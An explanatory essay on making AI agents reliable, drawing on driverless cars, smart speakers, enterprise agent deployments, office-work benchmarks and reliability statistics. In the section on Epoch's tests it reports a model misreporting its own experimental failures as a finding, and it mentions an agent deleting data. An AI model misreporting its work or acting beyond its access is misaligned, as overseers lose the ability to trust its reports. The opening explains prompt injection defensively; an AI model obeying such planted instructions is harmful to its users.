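Agents read emails, web pages and documents from strangers, some of which may contain instructions meant for the agent. The model receives both its user's request and the stranger's document as text, and it can't always tell which instructions to follow. Training makes models better at ignoring the stranger's instructions, but not completely reliable. A high success rate on ordinary requests is little evidence that a model will resist these attacks, because an attacker chooses the input and can reuse whatever works. Having several copies of the model vote also offers little protection, since every copy reads the same document.

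Permissions contain this problem better than training does, because they hold even when the model follows a malicious instruction. If an agent can read customers' emails but can only pay refunds to the original card, no email can make it pay anyone else. Such limits can make an assistant less useful, since people often want one that can both read their mail and act on it. A designer can keep some of that usefulness by having one agent read the mail and fill in a form with a few fixed fields, such as a booking number and a date. Ordinary code then checks the form against the database before taking any action. A hostile email could still cause the agent to enter the wrong booking number, but it couldn't add a new kind of action.

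## What does the record of driverless cars show?

Developers of driverless cars have long combined narrow limits, redundancy, checks and human help, so their record is the longest-running test of whether these methods can make an AI system dependable. Driving, like refund work, is mostly routine with many different rare situations, but a driving mistake can kill someone. The software can only drive, so it has nothing like general intelligence.

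### From demonstration to paid service

In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a 2,800-mile trip across the United States, while the two researchers on board worked the pedals. Ten years later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert race set up by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo. Around 2014 Karpathy rode through Palo Alto in one of its cars. He told Patel that the drive was essentially perfect, and that he had thought a product was very close.

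Others also expected driverless cars within a few years. In 2012 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In March 2018 Waymo planned to add up to 20,000 Jaguars to its fleet within a few years, enough for about a million trips a day. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would "for sure" have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. It had none at the end of that year.

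Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, eight years after Brin's remark. By February 2026 it was giving over 400,000 rides a week with a fleet of 3,000 cars, and by November more than half a million a week, according to Fortune. The November rate is still only about 7% of the daily rate Waymo had in mind in 2018.

Two of its rivals had dropped out by then. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona, while the employee supposed to be watching the road looked at her phone. In October 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down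 the programmes.

Getting from the 1995 trip to the Phoenix service took 25 years partly because driverless cars needed a new ability, though one much narrower than general intelligence. Neural networks that could reliably pick out a pedestrian in a camera image became practical only after 2012.

### What closed the gap

Engineers class Waymo's system as Level 4, which means the software does all the driving and needs nobody at the wheel. It does so only under stated conditions, such as particular streets and weather. These limits are like restricting a refund agent to simple tickets. Several other methods make the remaining job easier or its failures less severe.

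| Method | How it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed maps | The car has the lanes, kerbs and signals on file before it arrives | Roadworks change the street overnight |
| Redundant sensors | Cameras, radar and laser scanners measure the same scene in different ways | The sensors detect every cone, but the software misjudges what the cones mean |
| Simulation | Developers can replay and vary a rare event thousands of times | Nobody has recorded or imagined the next event |
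| Staged expansion | Failures appear while few cars are exposed to them | A new kind of road brings new kinds of failure |
| Safe stop | The car pulls over when it can't continue | Pulling over can itself do harm, as in the Cruise crash |
| Remote staff | A person interprets a confusing scene | The person is wrong, or the car doesn't ask |

Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). When Waymo enters a new city, it starts with closed-course trials and then tests in phases on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its driverless mileage grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to about 40 million in 2024.

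A large fleet also encounters rare situations often. Waymo estimates that a person drives less than a million miles in a lifetime, so most people will never encounter a situation that arises once in a million miles. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week and would encounter it about four times a week. When an engineer fixes the software, the fix applies to every car. Waymo can therefore patch rare failures much faster than a single refund desk can.

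Simulation lets developers test situations too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in each driver's place. The software avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are Waymo's own simulations, and real drivers might have reacted differently to its car.

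### How much do people help?

When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous scene, it can send a question to a remote worker while it keeps driving. The worker might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software compares the advice with what its sensors detect and either follows or rejects it. Waymo described this process in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. His office released the letter together with a driverless-truck company's reply, Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Remote workers do not watch the cars continuously. They answer within seconds on average, and the car usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. If the connection fails, the car can keep driving on its own until it finds a place to pull over.

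According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars in the fleet. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to disclose how often their cars request help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo's staffing limits how much human help each ride can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Spread over 400,000 weekly rides, that is at most 1 minute and 46 seconds per ride, and a car drives about ten miles per ride, including the empty stretches between passengers. The true average must be well below that time, because a car can get an answer within seconds only if some of the staff are free. The seventy also include the team that handles collisions and talks to the police.

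A few seconds of remote help can still decide whether a trip goes well. In one case that federal investigators examined, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The senator's report cites this case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. A car can check whether a suggested path is clear of obstacles, but this one asked for help because it could not interpret the scene, so it may have had no good way to check the answer.

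Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets a worker prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February it had used this only in training. Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars at up to 10 miles per hour. Karpathy sees remote staff as a reason not to overstate the cars' independence, since in a sense the companies have just moved the driver out of passengers' sight.

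### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo compares their crashes, which federal rules require it to report, with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

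Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. If each mile is a task and an injury crash is a failure, human drivers succeed on 99.9996% of miles and Waymo's cars on 99.99993%, an improvement of three quarters of a nine. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%.

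Waymo's employees ran this analysis, but they have published the method in peer-reviewed journals and made the data public. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, studied the same question using a different method. They read the description of each driverless-car crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They discarded 78% of the crashes as too minor and compared the rest with police records.

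| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million, to June 2026 | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| All crashes worth reporting to police | – | 68% fewer |
| Injury crashes | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Injury crashes in San Francisco | 90% fewer | 76% fewer |

The close agreement on injuries is reassuring, though the IIHS figure is based on only 14 Waymo crashes. The studies are also not fully independent, because both use the mileage Waymo publishes and the crash reports it files, and two of the three IIHS researchers had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff.

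The size of the advantage depends heavily on which human drivers the cars are compared with. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Against the IIHS figure, Waymo's current crash rate in the city would be 47% lower instead of 90% lower. The 47% probably understates the advantage, because Waymo counts minor injuries that would never reach a police record.

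Some of the benefit arises because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept had nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that its cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, a measure that doesn't depend on having passengers. Waymo's cars have not driven far enough for deaths to be compared. At the rate Teoh and colleagues give, human drivers would have been in only about six fatal crashes over the same distance.

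Being safer than the average driver is also a modest standard, because that average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than human drivers does not by itself make a service safe. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, described the cars as safer than people "on a limited scale."

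The overall injury figure has stopped improving. Waymo (2026) had already reported 82% fewer injury crashes at 170 million miles. If the cars' injury rate had halved over the next 100 million miles, the cumulative figure would have risen to about 85%. But much of the remaining risk may be outside the software's control. About half of the injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and in the two-vehicle rear-end collisions that Teoh and colleagues examined, the Waymo car was in front 13 times and behind twice.

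### Why California closed its freeways to Waymo

None of these figures covers freeway rides, which Waymo began offering to passengers in 2025. In May 2026 it paused those rides and issued a recall because of how its cars handled construction zones. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), the recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. Waymo resumed freeway rides later that year.

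On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. The department called them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways, saying they pose an 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

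Waymo responded that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it also paused freeway rides in its other markets. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Its cars still carry passengers on city streets. By 30 November, the company had also issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

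Construction zones are common on American freeways, but crews lay out each one differently, so a car that has encountered thousands of them can still misread the next one. The spring correction evidently did not work for every new layout, which is the kind of failure the long-tail argument predicts. The incident also shows how errors can spread through a fleet, since cars that run the same software are more likely than human drivers to repeat one another's mistakes.

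### Did the cars need general intelligence?

Someone who thinks engineering within limits was enough can point to Waymo's half a million rides a week and low injury rate, achieved with software that can only drive. Brooks's warning about special cases made an exception for systems that people carefully limit, as Waymo did with its cars. Those limits also contained the damage when freeway driving went wrong. The regulator withdrew permission for freeway driving, and the city service continued.

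A sceptic can reply that the service still uses the general intelligence of its remote workers and of the people who keep the maps current. And when a car misreads an unusual scene, it may do something hardly any sober driver would, such as trying to overtake police officers who are blocking the road.

Both accounts fit the facts. The record refutes the claim that only a machine that itself has general intelligence can automate a high-stakes job with a long tail of rare situations. Nobody reviews each turn before a Waymo car makes it, so the service counts as unsupervised use even with one adviser for every 43 cars. But the record doesn't show that the cars could operate without those advisers. Outsiders would need to know how often the cars request help, and what would have happened without an answer, to judge how close they are to doing so.

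Human drivers have general intelligence, yet they injure people more often than driverless cars do, which suggests that general intelligence isn't enough for safe driving. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh attributes the cars' advantage to their not getting drunk or distracted and, to the institute's knowledge, not speeding. On city streets, constant attention appears to prevent more injuries than a better understanding of strange scenes would, though understanding mattered more in the freeway incidents.

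### How far does the comparison with office software hold?

Karpathy thinks self-driving offers good analogies for agents, and has asked what will do for agents what hidden remote workers do for driverless cars. An office agent has an easier job in several ways. An airline can often recover the money from a wrong refund, so its agent doesn't need a failure rate below one in a million. The agent's developer can change an instruction in an afternoon and test it on last year's requests, whereas Waymo has to show that a correction works among real trucks and construction crews.

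Other differences favour the car. Every trip has the same aim, and the rules of the road change slowly, whereas an assistant may have to sort receipts in the morning and answer a complaint in the afternoon. Handling refunds is more like driving in a mapped city than a general assistant's work is, so the success of driverless taxis is better evidence about refunds than about office work as a whole. Car makers also learn of their worst failures sooner, because sensors register a collision almost at once, while a wrongly refused refund can go unnoticed.

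A driverless car can pull over when it can't continue safely, but this safeguard only partly carries over to language-model agents. Before it acts, an agent can stop more safely than a car, because delaying a refund for a few days is less dangerous than stopping abruptly at 65 miles per hour. Once the agent has sent an email or cancelled the last seat on a flight, stopping may not prevent the harm if the action was a mistake.

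An airline could use remote staff as Waymo does. If a clerk needs ten minutes to settle a refund request, an average of 1 minute and 46 seconds of human time per request would let the AI agent hand over at most 18% of its cases. That is generous if the agent hands over the hard ones. But if its confidence were as uninformative as that of most agents in the Princeton group's airline tests, it would often ask for help with easy requests and settle hard ones alone.

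## How have everyday products built on language models fared?

US rules require Waymo to report its crashes, so outsiders can estimate how often its cars fail. Nobody keeps a similar count of the alarms voice assistants fail to set or the forms office agents fill in wrongly. Most of what we know about these products comes from reviews, update notes, surveys of developers and a few independent tests. This evidence shows fairly clearly which jobs people hand to agents, but it seldom includes a failure rate.

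### Did smart speakers get worse at lights and timers?

Older voice assistants such as Google Assistant and the original Alexa worked largely by rules. They compared the user's words with a list of known commands and device names, and if nothing matched, they replied that they couldn't help. In autumn 2025 Google began moving its smart speakers to Gemini for Home, which runs on its Gemini language models. Amazon's equivalent is Alexa+.

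Owners of Google's speakers spent most of the following year complaining, according to *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026). Some of the faults probably had little to do with language. Around the end of June 2026, speakers took up to a minute to reply or did not reply at all, according to *There's a fix on the way for Google Home devices* (Schenck, 2026). In early November, alarms and timers in parts of Canada went wrong for several days. *Google fixes daylight saving time bug* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a clock problem that affected Lenovo's devices as well as Google's. Keeping time doesn't require a language model, so a better model would probably not have helped.

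Other faults did involve working out what the user wanted. When several devices fitted a request, Gemini guessed which one the user meant. It declined some commands it should have carried out, and it sometimes lost track of which lights it had just turned off. Asked to stop the music, it might reply that nothing was playing. *Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that lights with non-English names stopped responding to voice commands in September.

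Google released two rounds of fixes in November. The first lets the assistant ask which device the user means instead of guessing (Keverenge, 2026, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands*). The second corrected the lost context and finished speeding up common commands for people in Google's early-access programme (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*). One Reddit user said his speakers had "gone back from unusable to usable." A colleague of Steele's at Android Authority agreed that timers and lights now respond quickly.

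These are the impressions of people who chose to post, and others in the same discussion still complained of mistakes. They were also comparing Gemini with a reduced product, because Google had removed features from the old Assistant in 2024 and 2025. Some users suspect that Google weakened it on purpose. Google will retire Assistant from these devices on 2 August 2027, and after that nobody will be able to switch back.

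In November, Alexa users could still return to the old version. The German reviewer Martin Thalberg did so after a week with early access to Alexa+, and he explains why in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026). Lights took longer to respond, and the assistant mixed up rooms and devices or no longer recognised them. On one occasion, he named a lamp and a brightness, and Alexa+ tried to turn up the heating. He writes that he preferred it when the old Alexa said it didn't know how to help.

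This account covers one man's week with one household's devices, but his explanation also fits Google's problems. Both companies use a language model to turn commands into actions. The model takes time to run, and it can turn a phrase into almost any action the house allows. A rule-based assistant usually does nothing when it doesn't recognise a command, whereas a language model is more likely to find some interpretation and act on it. Google's new follow-up question makes its assistant somewhat less likely to act on a misreading.

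A designer could restore more of it by having ordinary code carry out any command that exactly matches a known one and calling the model only for the rest. "Kitchen light on" would then work as it did in 2020, and "make it cosy in here" would go to the model.

A failed light command does little harm, but people expect very high reliability because the wall switch nearly always works. In a household that gives 30 voice commands a day, an assistant with 99% reliability fails about every three days, and one with 99.9% about once a month. The old assistants could control a lamp without general intelligence. Their replacements were far more capable overall, but in the first year many users found them worse at this task.

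Meanwhile the companies kept adding harder jobs. In July Amazon extended Alexa+'s smart-home controls and payment options, according to *Alexa+ just got a major free update* (Wilmot, 2026). By October Alexa+ could book a holiday, according to *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* (Wilmot, 2026). Getting the travel dates wrong could cost a user hundreds of dollars, whereas mistaking a lamp for the heating is only a nuisance.

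### What happened to the Siri that Apple promised?

In June 2024 Apple showed a version of Siri that could draw on a user's own messages and files and act inside apps. In March 2025 it postponed the features to 2026. A Wisconsin School of Business article quotes CNBC as saying at the time that all consumer voice assistants had trouble with wrong answers and with automating tasks. Apple had already advertised the features and later settled a class-action lawsuit over the marketing, according to *What If Siri … Just Worked?*.

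The replacement, Siri AI, arrived in September 2026 with iOS 27 and runs on Google's Gemini models. Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri at Apple, said the company had torn down the old system and "rebuilt it from the ground up" (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). Apple evidently did not think patching the existing software would be enough, but the rebuild still took far less than general intelligence.

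Early users liked the new Siri. A tester for Cult of Mac repeated the three biggest demonstrations from Apple's presentation with his own data, and nearly all of them worked. This is a better test than the presentation because Apple had not chosen the data. A Techlicious reviewer asked Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm, asked which other alarms were close to it, and then said to turn those on as well. Siri turned on the ones at 7:33 and 7:36. A rule-based assistant would struggle to work out what "those" meant. The reviewer added that a couple of the most heavily advertised features still disappointed. *The New Siri AI*, a blog post from the test period, calls the assistant "reliably intelligent" but notes glitches in unusual cases.

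Christoffel (2026) reports in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* that the technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests after the release and came away impressed. Someone who makes 20 requests a day gets through 125 in about a week, so a test of that size exposes failures that happen every few days but can easily miss those that happen once a month. Christoffel also writes that years of disappointment had taught him to use Siri only for reminders, timers, music and messages. People with similar habits may take a while to discover both what the new version can do and where it fails.

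Siri AI and Gemini for Home both run on Gemini models, but reviewers praised Siri AI from its earliest test version, while many Gemini for Home owners complained for a year. The two products may use different model versions, and Apple had taken two extra years. Still, the contrast suggests that much of an assistant's reliability depends on the software around the model and on how many other companies' devices the assistant has to control.

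### How do companies keep agents under control?

The most detailed evidence on business agents comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from Berkeley, IBM and other institutions, interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users between April and November 2025. They also surveyed people who build agents. Of 306 valid responses, they kept the 86 that described a system in regular or pilot use. Respondents could skip questions, so some of the survey's percentages rest on far fewer answers.

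| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| It takes fewer than five | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| People check whether its output is correct | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Another language model judges the output | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| Fixed rules check the output | 42% | 31 survey answers |
| Developers laid out the sequence of work in advance | 80% | 20 interviews |
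| The team uses a standard model without further training | 70% | 20 interviews |
| The team has no benchmark of its own | 75% | 20 interviews |

One team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to carry out each stage but can't change the order or the goal. Several other teams gave their agents read-only access, or a test environment in which rules check every change before it reaches the live system.

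Stopping an agent after ten steps limits how far errors can compound. If the agent gets 99% of its steps right, a person who checks its work every ten steps will find an error in about one batch out of ten and can correct it before the agent builds on it. Pan and colleagues found that research prototypes run for many more steps than agents in use, which suggests that teams let agents take fewer steps when real customers are involved.

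At least two of the teams have a judge model score its confidence in each response. The scaffold sends the low-scoring responses to experts, who also check a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample is probably the more valuable of the two checks, because most models in the Princeton tests were poor at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

Reliability was the main difficulty in building agents, and new models did not automatically help. Instructions and tests that suited one model's behavior could stop working with its successor, so one team kept older models running alongside the new ones. A company that waits for a new model to fix its agent may therefore have new problems to fix when it switches.

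The 74% figure comes from 31 answers, so its standard error is about 8 percentage points, and many of the respondents came from the researchers' own networks. The study also covers only teams whose systems reached users, so it does not count the teams that tried the same methods and gave up.

In 2025, most of these systems depended on people to catch errors, which fits the view that today's models lack an essential ability. The more hopeful evidence is that the teams got useful work out of unreliable models with simple methods, and that 83% of those who had compared an agent with other software or with people doing the work preferred the agent. But most of these agents assisted people instead of automating their work, so their success is weak evidence that agents can work unsupervised. Pan and colleagues think that human checks may last as a deliberate part of the design, and not just until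 models improve.

### What changed by November 2026?

The interviewed teams mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long overtaken. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) covers more recent cases in banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers. Lorica warns that vendors or the companies themselves published most of the results.

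People still make the important decisions in his examples. At Duke Energy, an American utility, agents coordinate the engineering simulations used to plan the electricity grid, and engineers review the results. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, the documents a bank uses to make lending decisions, and its staff remain responsible for the final analysis. The bank has good reason to keep them in that role, because small error rates add up over a long chain. If each of 75 agents did its part correctly 99% of the time, their errors were independent and nobody caught them, fewer than half of the memos would be free of mistakes.

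Much of the work of making agents useful had little to do with the model. HEMA, a Dutch retailer, had spent years maintaining a catalogue of its teams, systems and software connections before it built an assistant on top of it. Tottenham Hotspur, the English football club, spent about two years combining customer records before it launched an agent to answer fans' questions. Even a highly intelligent agent can't tell a supporter which seat she has booked if three databases list different seats.

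The equipment maker Trane connected an agent to live data from heating and cooling systems. In the company's own benchmark, a diagnosis that used to take 20 minutes took about 20 seconds. The gain also depends on how often the agent is wrong, because a wrong diagnosis may lose a technician far more time than the agent saved.

Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, found that 88% of its AI proofs of concept had never reached widespread deployment. It has since built a platform that gives its teams shared tools for developing and running agents. The 88% figure is weak evidence of how often agents fail at their tasks, because a company can drop a trial for lack of money, clean data or anyone to maintain it.

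### How much freedom should a customer-service agent have?

Lyft, the ride-hailing company, splits its customer service between AI agents and people. Specialists who review support tickets write the instructions for agents that handle fairly simple problems. Engineers check the instructions and add automatic safeguards, such as one against an agent calling a tool that does not exist, and data scientists run the evaluations. The software sends sensitive cases involving fraud or safety to people.

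Within those limits, Lyft does not prescribe every step. Lyft's Nick Ung told Lorica that an agent with too rigid a script can't handle situations its developers did not foresee. By contrast, Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that agents dealing with outside customers followed especially restricted procedures. Those agents searched only chosen documents, carried out fixed sequences of actions and waited for human approval at critical points.

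Lorica distinguishes between limiting an agent's authority and limiting its reasoning. A strictly scripted refund agent would have no branch for the voucher from the merged airline, so it would have to reject the voucher or pass it to a person. A less scripted agent could look up the terms of the merger and propose a refund, while ordinary code still prevented it from paying more than the fare. This agent would be somewhat more likely to issue a wrong refund, but the payment limit would keep each loss small. The limit offers less protection when the agent's statements can themselves commit the company, as with Air Canada's chatbot.

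To judge whether such a service is dependable, an outsider would need to know how many cases the agent closes without human help and how many of those customers come back with the same problem. The first number can mislead on its own because a case also counts as closed when the customer gives up.

### Why did programmers adopt agents first?

A programmer can find out within minutes whether an agent's code runs and passes the tests. Pan and colleagues describe coding as rare in having such quick, automatic feedback. The insurance agent's developers may wait weeks to learn that an approval was late or that the insurer refused to pay. Programmers can also try a change in a copy of the project and read it before adding it to the original.

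Companies already required tests and a colleague's approval for code changes before language models existed, so they could give an agent the role of a junior programmer without inventing new controls. A refund department usually has no comparable way to test a refund before paying it.

Teams also gave coding agents more freedom than other agents. Only one of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let its agent explore solutions without a set plan. That agent maintained infrastructure software and worked only in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests. Teams were more careful with agents that dealt with live systems. One could only write bug reports for engineers to read, and another recommended repairs that engineers then carried out.

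The study is therefore only weak evidence of how much AI-written code goes into use without human review. Few teams let tests replace reviewers in late 2025, but the share has probably grown since, as agents have come to produce more code than people can comfortably read. Tests are an incomplete substitute for review, as the SWE-Gate experiment showed, and they don't stop an agent with too much access from doing damage, as in the Replit deletion.

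### Can the newest models do a day's office work?

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, including designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. Evaluators scored the agents' work on each task against a list of requirements that an employee's work would also have to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to an agent.

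In October, the two best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. The models may have met the easier requirements first, so 65% doesn't mean that the work is two thirds of the way to being automated. They did better on well-defined work such as coding than on work that required judgment or picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many samples of Epoch's charts but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

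GPT-6 Astra made a more worrying mistake in a pilot experiment. It set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have had no reason to doubt it. Errors like this make review time-consuming, because the reviewer has to check how the work was done as well as the result.

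Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index of AI capabilities. None met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

That result partly reflects how Epoch chooses the tasks. It had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch removes every task that models master, they will always appear to fail the remaining ones. The number of tasks removed each year may measure progress better than the average score does.

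The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has recorded rapid progress on a similar standard. Its Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the results are at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better models and better scaffolds both contributed to the rise. The best agent still produced work worse than a professional's on more than five in six projects.

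Both tests use projects that take skill and taste, and most everyday chores are smaller. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. By the company's own figures, the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task. The newer model's score is still well short of 90%.

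### What runs without review now?

The table sorts these jobs by how people use the software. It describes practice in late 2026, though some companies surely take more risks than others.

| Use | Examples | Why people accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | Lights, music, timers, quick factual questions | A failure costs little, and the user can often see or hear it at once |
| Unsupervised within tight limits | Simple customer-service cases, experiments with code in an isolated copy | Ordinary software blocks risky actions or passes the case to a person |
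| Reviewed before use | Credit memos, grid studies, insurance requests, research, most changes to live systems | A failure costs a lot, or nobody would notice it in time |

The difficulty of a job is a poor guide to which row it belongs in. Simulating a grid demands far more expertise than turning on a lamp, but the engineers review the simulation mainly because a bad plan could go unnoticed until somebody builds it. Alarms are in the first row more by custom than because they fit there. If a lamp stays dark, the user repeats the command, but someone whose alarm was never set finds out after missing the train. One of Google's November fixes was for sleep timers that the assistant had, in rare cases, failed to set.

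Nothing in the first two rows required general intelligence. The work in the third row is less conclusive. Some of it needs review because there is no quick way to check it, which better record-keeping or a different kind of test could change. GPT-6 Astra's misread experiment looks more like poor judgment, since the model had the empty answers available and could have checked why they were empty. Epoch's charting task shows that jobs can move out of the third row as models improve, although working "most of the time" was reliable enough there only because a bad chart is easy to see and quick to redo.

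## How could anyone show that a system is safe to leave alone?

Mistakes in refunds and prescriptions often go unnoticed, whereas a bad chart is easy to spot. Before a company leaves such a job to an agent, it has to decide what failure rate it will accept, and then find evidence that the agent's rate is lower.

### How much reliability does a job need?

Suppose a clerk's check of each refund costs $2 and catches every error, and a wrong refund costs $500. By the same break-even calculation as in the one-dollar review, skipping the check saves money only if the agent gets fewer than 0.4% of refunds wrong, so it must succeed more than 99.6% of the time.

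Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches a share *d* of errors, dropping it saves money when the failure rate is below 2/(500 × *d*). For a clerk who catches 70% of errors, the limit is 0.57%, so the agent needs to succeed only 99.43% of the time. A poor check is worth dropping at a higher failure rate because it prevents less harm. But this calculation doesn't show whether the agent is worth using. With this clerk, an agent that gets 10% of refunds wrong would cost $2 per request for the check and $15 for the errors she misses, or $17 in total. The airline might do better to have her process the refunds herself.

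The timing of failures matters too. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day and fails on 0.2% of them may make two mistakes every day, or 200 on one day in a hundred and none on the rest. If each mistake costs $500, the average loss is the same, and dropping the check saves money in both cases. But 200 angry customers at once could overwhelm the staff. If that doubled the cost of each failure, the limit on the failure rate would fall to 0.2%, which the agent would only just meet.

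A small daily check is also more likely to catch failures that come in clusters than failures spread evenly over time. If a clerk checks ten refunds each morning, at a cost of $20, she has an 89% chance of finding a mistake on the bad day, when a fifth of the refunds are wrong. She can then stop the agent before it makes most of the others. If the agent instead makes two mistakes every day, her ten checks will find one on only about 2% of days.

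The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. An airline that wrongly refuses a refund keeps the money, so the mistake can look like a gain in its own accounts.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose an agent fails each request with probability *f*, independently of the others. Its chance of handling *n* requests without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *f* with 95% confidence, a tester needs so many clean trials that an agent with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of completing them:

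(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) ≈ −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is very close to −*f*, so *f* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* independent trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Success rate to show | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,000 requests a day | Cost of checking at $2 each |
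|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 7 hours | $600 |
| 99.6% | 750 | 18 hours | $1,500 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 3 days | $6,000 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 30 days | $60,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 300 days | $600,000 |

A busy refund desk could gather enough evidence for its 99.6% in a day. Showing the 99.9% to 99.999% reliability that the Princeton researchers have in mind for unsupervised, high-stakes work would take between 3,000 and 300,000 trials without a failure. Similarly, the 99% time horizon is still unknown because METR would need many more tasks to measure it.

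An agent has to be much better than the standard to be likely to pass such a test. An agent that fails once in 20,000 requests fails half as often as a 99.99% standard allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 requests without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000. A tester can allow one failure, but then needs about 47,000 requests.

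Karpathy's rule that each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work applies to building a system, but showing that the system is that reliable gets ten times harder with each nine. A developer could therefore reach 99.999% reliability long before anyone could confirm it.

### When is a system too reliable to test?

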